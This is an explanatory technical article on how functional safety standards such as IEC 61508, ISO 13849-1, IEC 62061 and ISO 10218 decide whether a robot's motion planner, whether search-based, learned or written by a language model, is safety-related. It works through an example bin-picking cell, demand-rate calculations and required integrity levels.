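# How functional safety standards classify control software that generates its own motion plans

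## What functional safety standards govern and how a robot comes by its motion plan

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly. For example, a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate in its fence protects people only if the switch, the wiring and the logic behind them all work. The steel fence itself needs no such system to protect people, so it belongs to ordinary mechanical design. International standards give engineers a way to decide how dependable control and protective systems have to be, and to show that they are. The most general is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Narrower standards apply similar ideas to factory machinery and to robots.

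All of these standards were developed around control software whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance. Many robots now compute their own movements as they work, some with software trained on data and others from instructions written by a language model. Anyone who installs such a robot in a factory has to decide which parts of its software people's safety depends on, and what evidence each part needs.

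### The example cell and the basic terms

In a small factory cell, for example, an arm with six joints (a "six-axis" arm) stands beside a deep bin of loose metal parts. On every cycle, a camera above the bin records a depth image, software computes a new path to one of the parts, and the arm reaches in, grips the part and sets it down on a conveyor. A fence closes off three sides of the cell. The fourth is open because a worker occasionally comes in to refill the bin, standing well within the arm's reach. A laser scanner near the floor monitors this opening, and when it detects a person, a separate safety controller halts the arm. This is a protective stop, after which work can resume once the worker has left and pressed a reset button outside.

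IEC 61508 calls the machine whose hazards need managing the equipment under control. Here that means the arm, gripper, bin and conveyor together. Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, warns in *Functional Safety* (2026) against drawing this boundary too tightly. Lundteigen gives the example of a ship's propeller, which makes little sense to analyze without the engine that turns it. An analyst who considered only the arm would likewise miss the danger of a worker's hand being caught between the gripper and the bin wall. Lundteigen also leaves protective systems outside the boundary because designers add them only after assessing the hazards, so the scanner is not part of the equipment under control.

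The ordinary control system takes in signals from the machine or an operator and produces the outputs that make the machine run as intended. In the cell, it consists of the robot controller and the computer that plans the paths. The IEC definition treats the control system as separate from the equipment, while a draft revision of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* counts it as part of the robot. This difference matters little in practice, because the risk analysis has to cover both the equipment and its control system.

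A safety function brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. An example is bringing the arm to a standstill before a person who walks in through the opening can touch it. "Make the cell safe" is too general to qualify. In the example, the scanner detects the person, the safety controller evaluates the signal, and the final circuits cut power to the motors and apply the brakes. The function includes all of these steps. The equipment that carries them out is the safety-related system, provided that someone has designated it for the purpose and that it meets a stated integrity, meaning a stated degree of dependability. The robot controller also halts the arm many times an hour, for instance when the conveyor is full, but nobody has designated it for safety or relies on those halts for protection.

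In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022), safety engineering consultant Derek Fowler points out that an ordinary control system can be safety-related in its own right if it contributes significantly to the safety of the equipment. He cites railway signalling and air traffic control as examples of control systems. A motion planner is also part of the ordinary control system, so classifying it starts with asking whether it contributes significantly to safety.

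### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures are one of the two kinds of failure in protective equipment. Examples include relay contacts welding shut, capacitors drying out and lenses clouding over. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but manufacturers can measure the failure rate over many units.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake that somebody built in. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety at work, lists typical triggers, including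 a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incomplete sensor data. Suppose the company that built the example cell set the scanner's detection field half a metre too short. The worker would be in danger on every visit even though the scanner worked as configured, and replacing it with a new one with the same settings would not help.

Software failures are all systematic, because a program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and stored state, it does the same thing on its millionth run as on its first, so a failure comes from the specification, the design or the code, unless the underlying hardware is at fault. This holds even for programs that look unpredictable. Many path-search algorithms draw random numbers, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different paths, but the random numbers are inputs too. If one draw sends the gripper into the bin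 wall, the same draw in the same situation will do so again, and the remedy is to change the program. A neural network that handles an unusual shape badly also fails systematically, although the cause may lie in its training data rather than in any line of code.

Duplication, the usual defence against random failure, does much less against systematic failure, because two copies of one program fail together, while two relays rarely weld shut in the same second. According to the introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard still allows developers to claim the target failure rate for a safety function once they have met every requirement in the standard. For software, the claim therefore depends on how people specified, wrote, reviewed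 and tested the program.

According to Lundteigen, protective logic ran on electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many specialists objected that software faults could stay hidden for years and that any later edit might introduce new ones. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to answer these objections. Learned software raises these doubts again because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, its development is driven less by a specification and more by data. Without a full specification, it is harder to argue that software is safe because of the method used to develop it.

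### What SIL and PL grade

Some safety functions need to be more dependable than others. IEC 61508 has four grades, the safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, has five performance levels, PL a to PL e, with PL e the highest. In machinery, both scales correspond to ranges of the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of the safety function per hour. A scanner that misses a person has failed dangerously, but reporting a person who is not there doesn't count towards the PFH because it only halts production.

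Lundteigen explains that standards use grades as well as a failure frequency because the frequency gives engineers little guidance on hardware architecture, programming practice or tools, and leaves out some kinds of failure. Each grade comes with requirements for both software and hardware, and a SIL 3 function has to meet more and stricter requirements than a SIL 1 function.

A grade belongs to a safety function. Fowler cites a note in the IEC definition saying that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". In sales brochures, "SIL 2 scanner" is shorthand for a scanner that is good enough to form part of a safety function up to SIL 2. The current edition of IEC 62061, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), uses the more precise term "maximum SIL" for a subsystem. So nobody can say what SIL a motion planner has or needs without first naming a safety function that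 it helps to perform.

### How the standards fit together

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC sort machinery standards into types. Type-A standards set out principles for all machines, type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines, and type-C standards cover a particular machine or group of machines. Where a type-C standard differs from the others, it takes precedence for the machines it covers.

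| Standard | Subject | Use in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (type A) | Risk assessment and risk reduction | Finding the hazards and choosing measures against them |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general, for any industry | Developing the scanner, the safety controller and other complex electronics |
| ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 (type B) | Safety-related control systems of machines | Designing the function that stops the arm |
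| ISO 10218-1 (type C) | The industrial robot | Building the arm and its controller |
| ISO 10218-2 (type C) | Robot applications and cells | Putting the whole cell together |

Safety work starts with ISO 12100. Lundteigen (2026) describes the procedure in *Machine Safety*. The designer defines the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk, and reduces it where it is too high. The limits include foreseeable misuse, which in the example cell would cover a worker who leans in to free a jammed part without waiting for the arm to stop. Risk reduction measures have a fixed order of priority. The designer first tries to remove the hazard through the design itself, perhaps with a chute that lets the worker fill the bin from outside the fence. If a chute won't work because the parts arrive on heavy pallets, the designer next turns to protective devices such as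 the scanner. Warnings, training and protective equipment address the remaining risk. Functional safety applies at the second step, when a protective measure depends on a control system.

IEC 61508 is the parent document. Its 2010 edition has seven parts, the first four of them mandatory, and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date for the third edition. Makers of controllers and sensors use IEC 61508 directly, while machine builders mostly use one of two machinery standards, ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. Both exist because machine builders already knew ISO 13849-1, which dates from 1999 and grew out of an older European standard, when IEC 62061 arrived as the machinery version of IEC 61508. Builders may use either. ISO 13849-1 limits designers to five predefined architectures and IEC 62061 allows more freedom, but both aim for the same risk reduction.

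ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 also have limits that matter for planning software. The introduction to ISO 13849-1 restricts its scope to the safety-related part of the control system (ISO, 2023), so a planner that carries no safety function falls outside it. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems to IEC 61508.

ISO 10218-1, Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery. The arm ships without a gripper or a task, and most of its hazards depend on what someone later does with it. The manufacturer has to provide features such as emergency stop, protective stop, speed monitoring and limits on the arm's range. No clause heading in Part 1 names motion planning. Part 2 addresses the integrator, the company that turns the arm into a working installation. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a "robot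 application" includes the gripper, the workpieces, the intended use and the task program, and becomes a "robot cell" once safeguards protect people from it. The integrator therefore has to assess the program that directs the arm. In the example cell, that program calls software to compute a path to the parts instead of containing the path itself.

### From a goal to a motor command

A robot's movement takes shape in four steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

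The software first produces a goal for the motion. Its vision component finds a part in the depth image and selects a grasp, which is a position and orientation for the gripper described by six numbers. A calculation called inverse kinematics converts these into six joint angles. More than one set of angles usually works. Many common arms can reach the same grasp in up to eight postures, such as elbow up or elbow down, and the software has to choose one.

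The next step is to find a path, a continuous series of postures from the present one to the goal. The path can be written as a curve q(s), where q is the six joint angles and s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The planner tests postures along the curve for collisions against a geometric model of the cell, which includes the bin walls, the fence, the conveyor and the arm itself. The test is only as accurate as the model. If a forklift has nudged the bin five centimetres since it was last measured, the planner uses the old position. Unless a sensor adds the worker to the model, the planner treats a path through the worker's shoulder as collision-free.

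A path doesn't specify speed, so the third step assigns a time to every point on it. This produces a trajectory, q(s(t)), within limits on the speed, acceleration and torque of each joint. Running the same path in half the time doubles every joint speed and quadruples both every joint acceleration and the arm's kinetic energy at each point. Two trajectories along the same path can therefore differ greatly in stopping distance and in how hard the arm hits anything in its way.

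The servo commands come last. At fixed intervals, typically a few milliseconds or less, the controller reads the next point of the trajectory and sends each joint's drive a target position. The drive compares the target with the reading from a sensor on the motor and adjusts the current to reduce the difference. It does this for any target within its limits, whether an engineer approved the path last year or a computer produced it a tenth of a second ago.

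### Four sources of a plan

For most of the history of industrial robots, a person supplied the motion plan. To create a fixed taught program, a programmer steers the arm through the task with a handheld control unit, stores a series of points, and chooses the speeds and the type of movement between them. The controller computes the rest of the motion the same way each time, so the goal, path and timing are all set in advance. Some programs branch on a signal or shift a point by a measured offset, but the range of movement stays small enough for someone to run the program slowly, watch it and correct it before production starts.

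The example cell cannot work like that, because the parts lie differently after every pick. Its planner has to search for a path on each cycle. One large family of planning algorithms tries random postures, discards those that collide and links the others until a chain connects start and goal. Another starts with a rough path and adjusts it step by step to shorten it and keep it clear of obstacles. Engineers can specify and test the rules of the search, but not every path it will produce. They also have to allow for the chance that the search may find no path in the time available or, because it usually tests postures at intervals, miss a thin obstacle between two of them.

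A learned planner gets its behaviour from training on recorded demonstrations, simulated trials or both. Some learned planners produce a complete path, which conventional software can check for collisions before the arm moves. Others, known as neural policies, repeatedly take in camera images and joint angles and output the next fraction of a second of movement. They determine goal, path and timing in a single computation, and there is never a complete path to inspect. A neural policy can also work without any code about bin walls, in which case the gripper avoids them because training demonstrated or rewarded doing so.

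The fourth source is a language model, the kind of software behind chat assistants. A supervisor types "empty the left half of the bin first and leave any bent parts", and the model writes a robot program or a list of calls to ready-made routines such as "move to" and "grip". Its output usually sets goals and their order, and a conventional planner or the robot controller works out the movement, though a generated program can also contain speeds and coordinates. If the model writes the program once and an engineer reviews and tries it out before production, the result resembles a taught program, but if it writes new instructions while the cell is running, the arm acts on them before anyone has seen them.

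Real cells often mix these sources. The owner of the example cell might keep the search algorithm for reaching into the bin, use a taught movement for the unchanging stretch to the conveyor, and later add a learned component that proposes grasps. The scanner and the safety controller could stay unchanged, provided the new movements are no faster and the arm takes no longer to stop.

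## Deciding whether the planner is part of a safety function

Functional safety standards count a control function as part of the safety-related system if people's safety relies on it, however simple or complex its software is. In the example cell, nobody relies on the planner to protect the worker, so the owner can replace the planner without changing the scanner.

Whether an alarm is safety-related can depend on how reliable people claim it is. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, alarms that alert plant operators are not normally safety-related. Once someone claims that the alarm and the operator together will fail less than one time in ten, both become part of a safety-related system, even if the equipment has not changed.

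Simple equipment can be safety-related while complicated equipment beside it is not. An IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* gives the speed control of a machine tool's motor as an example of a safety-related system built into a machine. Such a speed control can be a few lines of code that compare a speed with a limit. A neural network that plans every movement of a robot arm, however, may perform no safety function.

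### The worst-command test

Reliance on a planner is easy to overlook, because a planner that has behaved well for months looks like part of the protection. An engineer can check for it by imagining that the planner issues the worst possible command at the worst possible moment, and asking whether the remaining safety functions would still prevent harm. If they would, the planner is not part of a safety function; otherwise, somebody is relying on it, even if the risk assessment doesn't mention it. IEC 61508 does not state this test, but it follows from the definition of a safety-related system.

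The test suits planning software because it doesn't require anyone to predict which paths the planner will produce. The robot's data sheet gives the range of what the motors can do, and the worst command lies within that range. Only limits that a safety-related system enforces may narrow the range. A speed cap in the planner's settings doesn't count, since the fault that produces a bad path may also make the planner exceed the cap. A cap in the ordinary robot controller doesn't count either, unless the manufacturer has designated it as a safety function.

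In the example cell, the obvious worst command is a full-speed swing towards the opening just as the worker steps in. The protective stop still works because the motors have no power to follow any targets the planner sends. If the scanner instead only sent the planner a halt message, the worker's safety would depend on the planner acting on it.

Even when the safety function cuts the arm's power, whether the planner is part of that function depends on speed. Suppose the integrator measured the stopping distance with the arm moving at 1 metre per second, but the planner can command 2. With the same braking force, the arm needs four times the distance to stop, for instance 40 centimetres instead of 10. A scanner field sized for the lower speed is then too short, and the worker's safety has depended on the planner usually keeping the arm slower. To remove that dependence, the integrator can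 size the field for the arm's top speed or add a speed limit that is itself a safety function.

Some dangerous commands do not affect where the arm goes. If the gripper opens in mid-swing, 1.5 metres above the floor and moving at 2 metres per second, the metal part it was holding lands about 1.1 metres further on. At 4 metres per second the part lands about 2.2 metres away, perhaps on someone who has not triggered a stop because they are outside the scanner's field. An integrator who asks only whether the arm can hit anybody will miss this hazard.

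### The conditions in IEC 61508-1

IEC 61508-1 addresses the same question through the risk analysis of the equipment and its control system. It limits how far an analyst can rely on the control system rarely failing dangerously. Under clause 7.5.2.5 of the 2010 edition, which Fowler quotes, anyone who claims a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control function must treat the control system as "a safety-related control system". That rate is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation.

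The figure limits how low a failure rate an analyst may claim, though engineers new to the standard easily mistake it for a reliability target. It is also the upper limit of the SIL 1 range, so a developer who claims a lower rate is claiming the performance of a safety function and, according to a note to the clause, must meet the requirements for the corresponding SIL. The rate is for a single control function, but the requirements apply to the control system. A single optimistic claim about how reliably a planner avoids people can therefore bring the robot controller and the planning computer within the scope of the standard.

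The next clause, 7.5.2.6, sets conditions for leaving the control system outside the safety-related category. Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, another reproduction of IEC guidance, summarizes the version in the first edition:

- The analyst allows for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The analyst shows adequately that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
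- The analyst identifies all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system.
- The control system is separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

Fowler describes the 2010 clause in similar terms, with the same limit and a requirement for data to support the claimed rate. The standard accepts operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. For a planner, databases are little help because they mostly record hardware failures, and reliability analysis is difficult because software failures are all systematic. That leaves operating experience, which takes a long time to collect. As a rule of thumb, N hours without a dangerous failure support, with 95 percent confidence, a rate no higher than about 3/N. To support a claim of one dangerous failure in five years,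 a single cell would have to run without one for about fifteen years. Fifteen identical cells could do it in one year if nobody changed the software or the kind of work during that year.

An integrator who doesn't want to collect such data can assume that the planner fails often. The conditions permit this because they set no upper limit on the assumed failure rate, and the worst-command test is the extreme case of the same assumption. The other safety functions then have to be good enough to cope with frequent failures.

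Independence means that a fault in the planner cannot disable or weaken the function that has to stop the arm. Designers can lose it by adding a small convenience. For example, many laser scanners store several detection fields and switch between them on an outside signal. To avoid needless stops, a designer might let the planner select a smaller field while the arm is busy at the conveyor. A faulty planner could then select the small field while the arm is in the bin, so the planner is now part of the safety function. Sending the scanner's readings to the planner, so that it can plan around visitors, preserves independence if nothing the planner sends can reach the scanner.

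For the example cell, a useful list of foreseeable failures would include excessive speed, paths through the fence or the opening, dropped parts, an outdated model of the bin, and a restart at the wrong moment. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* says that companies install these systems mainly for economic reasons, but should still design and maintain them so that their failures don't put more demands on the protective system than its designers expected.

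### How often the safety function has to act

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act to prevent harm, and the demand rate is how often that happens. IEC 61508 distinguishes three modes. In low-demand mode, the function has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode, more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the machine safe as part of normal operation, so its failure leads to danger without another trigger.

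The demand mode depends on how people use the equipment, even when the protective action is the same. ESS's *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018), a draft analysis for the European Spallation Source, a neutron research centre in Sweden, covers two functions that shut down the same high-voltage supply. One acts when someone opens the access gate with the voltage on, and is rated low demand. The other acts when someone removes the access key, a routine part of entering, and is rated high demand.

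Engineers use the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for low demand mode, and the PFH for high demand and continuous operation. The difference matters for a planner. Suppose the planner in the cell steers the arm around the worker, and a separate function stops the arm whenever the two get too close. This stopping function has a single channel with no self-checks. It develops an average of two dangerous faults per million hours, and a technician tests it once a year. The cell runs round the clock.

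The first case is a good planner that needs stopping once in five years. A fault in the stopping function appears, on average, halfway between yearly tests, so it stays hidden for half a year (ESS's analysts also assumed the halfway point, but with a test every two years). The PFD is therefore 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. Multiplying by 0.2 demands per year gives 0.0018 accidents per year, or about one in 570 years. The planner and the stopping function both contribute to this figure, because an accident requires both to fail.

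A poor planner that needs stopping ten times an hour makes 87,600 demands per year on the stopping function. The next demand after a dangerous fault arrives within minutes, causes an accident and reveals the fault. Each dangerous fault therefore produces one accident, and the accident rate equals the fault rate, 0.0175 per year or one in 57 years. The earlier multiplication would give about 770 accidents per year because it wrongly assumes that a fault can stay hidden through many demands.

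A single formula covers both cases and everything between them. With λ for the rate of dangerous faults, D for the demand rate and T for the time between tests, the accident rate is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The bracket is the chance that a demand arrives after a fault and before the next test. If the fault occurs a time u before the test, the chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−Du), and averaging this over u from 0 to T gives the bracket. The whole expression is approximately λDT/2, the demand rate times the PFD, when demands are rare, and it approaches λ when they are frequent.

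| How often the planner needs stopping | Faults that lead to an accident before the yearly test | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 9% | 610 years |
| Once a year | 37% | 155 years |
| Once a month | 92% | 62 years |
| Ten times an hour | Practically 100% | 57 years |

(The formula gives 610 years where the simple multiplication gave 570, because it counts only the first accident after each fault.)

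The stopping function has to stop the poor planner 438,000 times as often as the good one, yet accidents are only about eleven times as frequent. Improving the poor planner a thousandfold, to one stop every hundred hours, would lower the accident rate by about 1 percent. At these demand rates, the planner's quality has almost no effect on safety, and reducing accidents requires a better stopping function. HSE notes that for functions with frequent demands and good self-checking, integrity depends heavily on how often the checks run. When demands come minutes apart, a check every few seconds can catch a fault before the next demand, but a yearly test rarely does.

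The equipment's SIL also depends on the measure. Its PFD of 0.0088 falls in the SIL 2 range for low demand (0.001 to 0.01), but its PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the SIL 1 range. A supplier's low-demand figure is therefore of little use for assessing a cell where the planner keeps triggering stops.

Machinery standards leave little room for the low-demand calculation anyway. IEC wrote the main body of IEC 62061 for high-demand and continuous use. Its supplementary guidance for machinery, IEC TS 63394 (2023), does not address low demand and does not count the ordinary control system as a risk reduction measure. The process-industry rules that ESS's analysts applied let an ordinary control loop count as a protective layer if it was independent of both the function under analysis and the initiating event, but with a failure probability no lower than one in ten. For a robot cell, it is safer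 to assume that the planner counts for no risk reduction and that the cell's protective functions operate in high-demand mode.

### Three versions of the example cell

In the cell as it stands, the planner only optimizes for short, quick paths to the parts and takes no account of people. The worker comes in several times a day to refill the bin, so the scanner's stopping function is in high-demand mode whatever the planner does. With the scanner's field sized for the arm's top speed and the thrown-part hazard dealt with, even the planner's worst command harms nobody, so the planner stays outside the safety-related system. Replacing the search algorithm with a learned planner doesn't change this, because the test already allows for anything the motors can do. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI technology into usage levels by its final impact on the system. It would put such a component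 at D, or at C if it can still affect the safety function indirectly.

Now suppose the owner wants to avoid losing production whenever the worker refills the bin. The owner adds cameras, lets the planner steer the arm around the worker, and replaces the simple stop at the opening with speed and separation monitoring, a safety function that stops the arm before a person comes closer than a calculated distance. The planner is still not safety-related, because the monitoring function stops the arm even if the planner aims it straight at the worker. But the planner determines how often the monitoring function has to act, as in the calculation above. The integrator should therefore design that function for frequent demands, even if the planner turns out to be good at avoiding the worker.

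This arrangement can change over time. After a quiet year, someone notices that the arm never comes near the worker and shortens the separation distance to save a few stops, or accepts a cheaper monitoring function because it rarely has to act. Either decision relies on the planner's steering for safety. Fowler gives a similar warning about a road where drivers and pedestrians avoid each other without a crossing. This may be adequate in light traffic, but it becomes much less effective as traffic grows, so any safety claim for it requires great care. A planner that avoids one worker who comes in six times a day may likewise do worse when three people work around the bin all morning.

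In the third version, the owner removes the monitoring function because it still halts the arm too often, and relies on steering to prevent contact. The planner's worst command would now drive the arm into the worker at full speed with nothing to stop it, so the planner is safety-related. It also operates in continuous mode, because its failure directly endangers the worker. Lundteigen's general rule is that control functions fall within functional safety when they run continuously in normal operation and safety depends on them, as in many machines and in railway signalling.

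HSE counts every element that a safety function requires as safety-related, including utilities, so the cameras, the software that recognizes people, the planning computer, its power supply and the link to the robot controller are safety-related along with the planner. Fowler's analysis of risk also separates two ways in which a safety function can fail. It can be lost, as when the camera freezes and the arm continues along its old path, or it can act wrongly and create a new danger, as when the planner steers the arm away from a shadow and into the worker. A planner that works exactly as designed may still be too slow for a worker who stumbles. Reliability figures don't cover that case, so the designer has to specify how quickly the steering must react and how much room it must leave.

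The owner could take the planner out of the safety-related system again, without bringing back the stops, if a separate safety function limited the arm's speed and force enough that contact couldn't injure anyone. The planner's worst command would then be harmless. This would be hard to achieve with a bin of sharp metal parts, since the part in the gripper can cut someone even at low speed.

### Machine learning in the ISO 12100 risk assessment

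ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), a technical report that offers guidance but imposes no requirements, applies the machinery risk assessment to learned software. It concludes that the ISO 12100 procedure can deal completely with the risks that AI brings to a machine, provided that the manufacturer specifies the intended use and the machine's operating limits.

The worst-command test shows why several of its examples have no effect on safety. One is a herbicide sprayer that uses image recognition to treat only the weeds. At worst it would spray everything, as an ordinary sprayer does, and in both machines a cab with a filter or raised air pressure protects the driver. Another is a laser cutter that uses over 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. When an attempt fails, the machine tries another way, and other machines of the same type learn from the successful retries.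 Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the software's choice of pins does not affect their safety.

The contrasting example is an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries goods around a plant. A conventional one follows fixed routes, mostly separated from people. The learned version chooses its own routes and speeds, and people may be anywhere along the way. According to ISO/TR 22100-5, this can increase the collision risk through higher speed, harder acceleration, sudden changes of direction and travel through places without enough clearance. Brake wear is also only partly predictable on variable routes, whereas its rate is known on a fixed route, and worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance. The same would apply to the brakes of the example arm if a new planner made protective stops more frequent.

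On a vehicle controlled by learned software, sensors that detect bystanders replace guards. They can slow or stop the vehicle, and their detection field can change with its speed and position. The vehicle's speed can also be limited so that contact does no harm. All of these measures depend on limits that the manufacturer sets in advance, and the planner stays outside the safety function only as long as something other than the learned software enforces those limits.

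ISO/TR 22100-5 excludes machines whose learned software may act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems. The efficiency-seeking planner and the planner that steers as a convenience are therefore within its scope, and the planner that is the only thing preventing contact is outside it. For the vehicle, ISO/TR 22100-5 lists adjusting the travel route when the sensors detect a bystander as a way to reduce risk, besides slowing and stopping. Adjusting the route can conflict with the exclusions, depending on which software does it. If conventional, safety-related software does it, there is no conflict. If the learned route planner does it and the manufacturer counts it as protection, the planner performs a safety function, and the manufacturer needs IEC 61508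 or a machinery standard derived from it to show that the function is dependable enough.

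## Setting the required integrity of functions that stop or limit motion

If the planner is not part of the safety-related system, another function has to stop the arm or limit its motion, and the integrator has to decide what level of integrity that function needs. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 each give a method for deriving the level from the risk, while ISO 10218 specifies levels for common robot functions. The two general methods are still useful because they show which assumptions about the arm's motion a level depends on.

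### Rating the refill task

Both methods rate the risk as it would be without the safety function. For the stop at the opening, the analyst therefore assumes that the worker walks in to refill the bin and the arm keeps picking.

ISO 13849-1 sets the required performance level (PLr) with a risk graph, a small decision tree. The analyst decides whether the injury would be serious or slight and normally reversible, whether people enter the danger zone rarely or often, and whether they would have a realistic chance of avoiding the harm.

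| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

The arm can crush a hand against the bin wall, so the injury is serious. Under the guidance in ISO 13849-1, exposure is frequent if it exceeds one visit every 15 minutes or one-twentieth of the operating time. If the worker comes in six times a day for four minutes, the exposure is 24 minutes out of 1,440, under 2 percent, and counts as seldom. Avoidance is scarcely possible because the worker is bent over the bin and the arm can cross a metre in half a second. Together, these ratings give a required performance level of PL d.

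With three people around the bin all morning, exposure would become frequent and the required performance level would rise to PL e. The integrator could bring it back to PL d by slowing the arm enough that people had time to step aside. A safety function would then have to enforce the low speed, because a setting in the planner doesn't justify the lower level.

Under IEC 62061, the analyst scores severity from 1 to 4, then adds up scores of at most 5 each for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the difficulty of avoiding harm. In the cell, exposure scores 4 because the worker makes several visits a day of less than ten minutes. Probability scores 5 because the arm reaches into the bin on every cycle, so a dangerous encounter is very likely without the stop. Avoidance scores 3 because the worker could only rarely avoid harm. The total is 12. A total of 11 to 13 gives SIL 2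 if the worst likely injury is a broken limb or a lost finger (severity 3), and SIL 3 if it is death or the loss of an arm (severity 4). The risk graph puts all of these injuries in one class, so the two methods can give different answers for the same task.

In this cell, an integrator who wants to keep the planner out of the safety function has to score the task as if the planner ignored people. Lowering the probability score from 5 to 2 because the planner steers around them would bring the total to 9 and, at severity 3, the requirement to SIL 1. ISO 13849-1 similarly lets an analyst lower the required performance level by one if they can justify a low probability of the hazardous event. Either adjustment would rely on the planner for safety here.

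### The failure rates behind the grades

The table gives the PFH range for each grade. The last column expresses this range as the average time between dangerous failures of the function, assuming the machine runs round the clock.

| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | SIL | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 to 38 years |
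| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

SIL 1 spans two performance levels, so a supplier's claim of SIL 1 does not by itself show that a function meets PL c. For machine control systems, IEC defines three levels, SIL 1 to SIL 3, and omits SIL 4.

### What ISO 10218 requires

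The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 applied one general rule to the safety functions of robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give it as PL d with a category 3 architecture, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1. In a category 3 architecture, the safety function still works after a single fault. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, so that one can stop the arm if the other fails. With a hardware fault tolerance of 1, it likewise takes at least two faults to lose the function. The rule applied to stop buttons and speed monitors alike, on robots ranging from tabletop arms to car-body welders.

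The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218 names the safety functions and gives each a level in Annex C. The European Union has recognised this edition since September 2026 as a way to meet its machinery law. Functions that need PL d or SIL 2 no longer have to use two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controllers, lists the accepted alternatives as PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, and SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ferraro and colleagues add that PL d with a PFH below the same figure also qualifies.

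The odd-looking number came out of years of debate in the ISO committee, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices. A single channel with self-checks (category 2) reaches it if the channel averages 62 years between dangerous failures and the checks catch 90 percent of them. The old rule accepted two channels with checks that caught only 60 percent, and each channel would need to average at least 43 years to reach the same number. The article argues against requiring two channels because modern semiconductors can be very reliable and can check themselves often, and because systematic failures are a bigger concern than random ones in complex electronics.

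The PL grades go up in powers of ten, and on that logarithmic scale 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ lies about two-thirds of the way towards the worse end of the PL d range. The stricter limit therefore removes only about the worst third of the range. ELE Times also describes the figure as lying in the better half, which is true on a linear scale, where the midpoint is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. The limit will still be hard to meet with one channel, according to Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, a preview of the final drafts by the committee's convenor, who works at the robot maker Universal Robots.

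### Binding levels and default levels

Published accounts disagree about whether the new levels are binding. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* places the list of functions in an "informative" annex, which would make it guidance. But the contents pages that ISO published for Part 1 and for *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) both mark Annex C as normative, meaning binding. IBF Solutions may have had in mind Part 2's informative annex on this subject, Annex E, which gives a worked example of how to determine a required level.

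An integrator can depart from the levels in Part 2, which IBF Solutions calls default levels. KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), which is based on the final draft, describes two ways to comply. Each safety function must meet either the level in the annex or a level that the integrator derives from a risk assessment. The integrator may choose any assessment method that satisfies ISO 12100 but must use the risk parameters and thresholds in the standard, so two integrators with similar cells should arrive at similar levels. Deriving a level takes more documentation than using the one in the annex.

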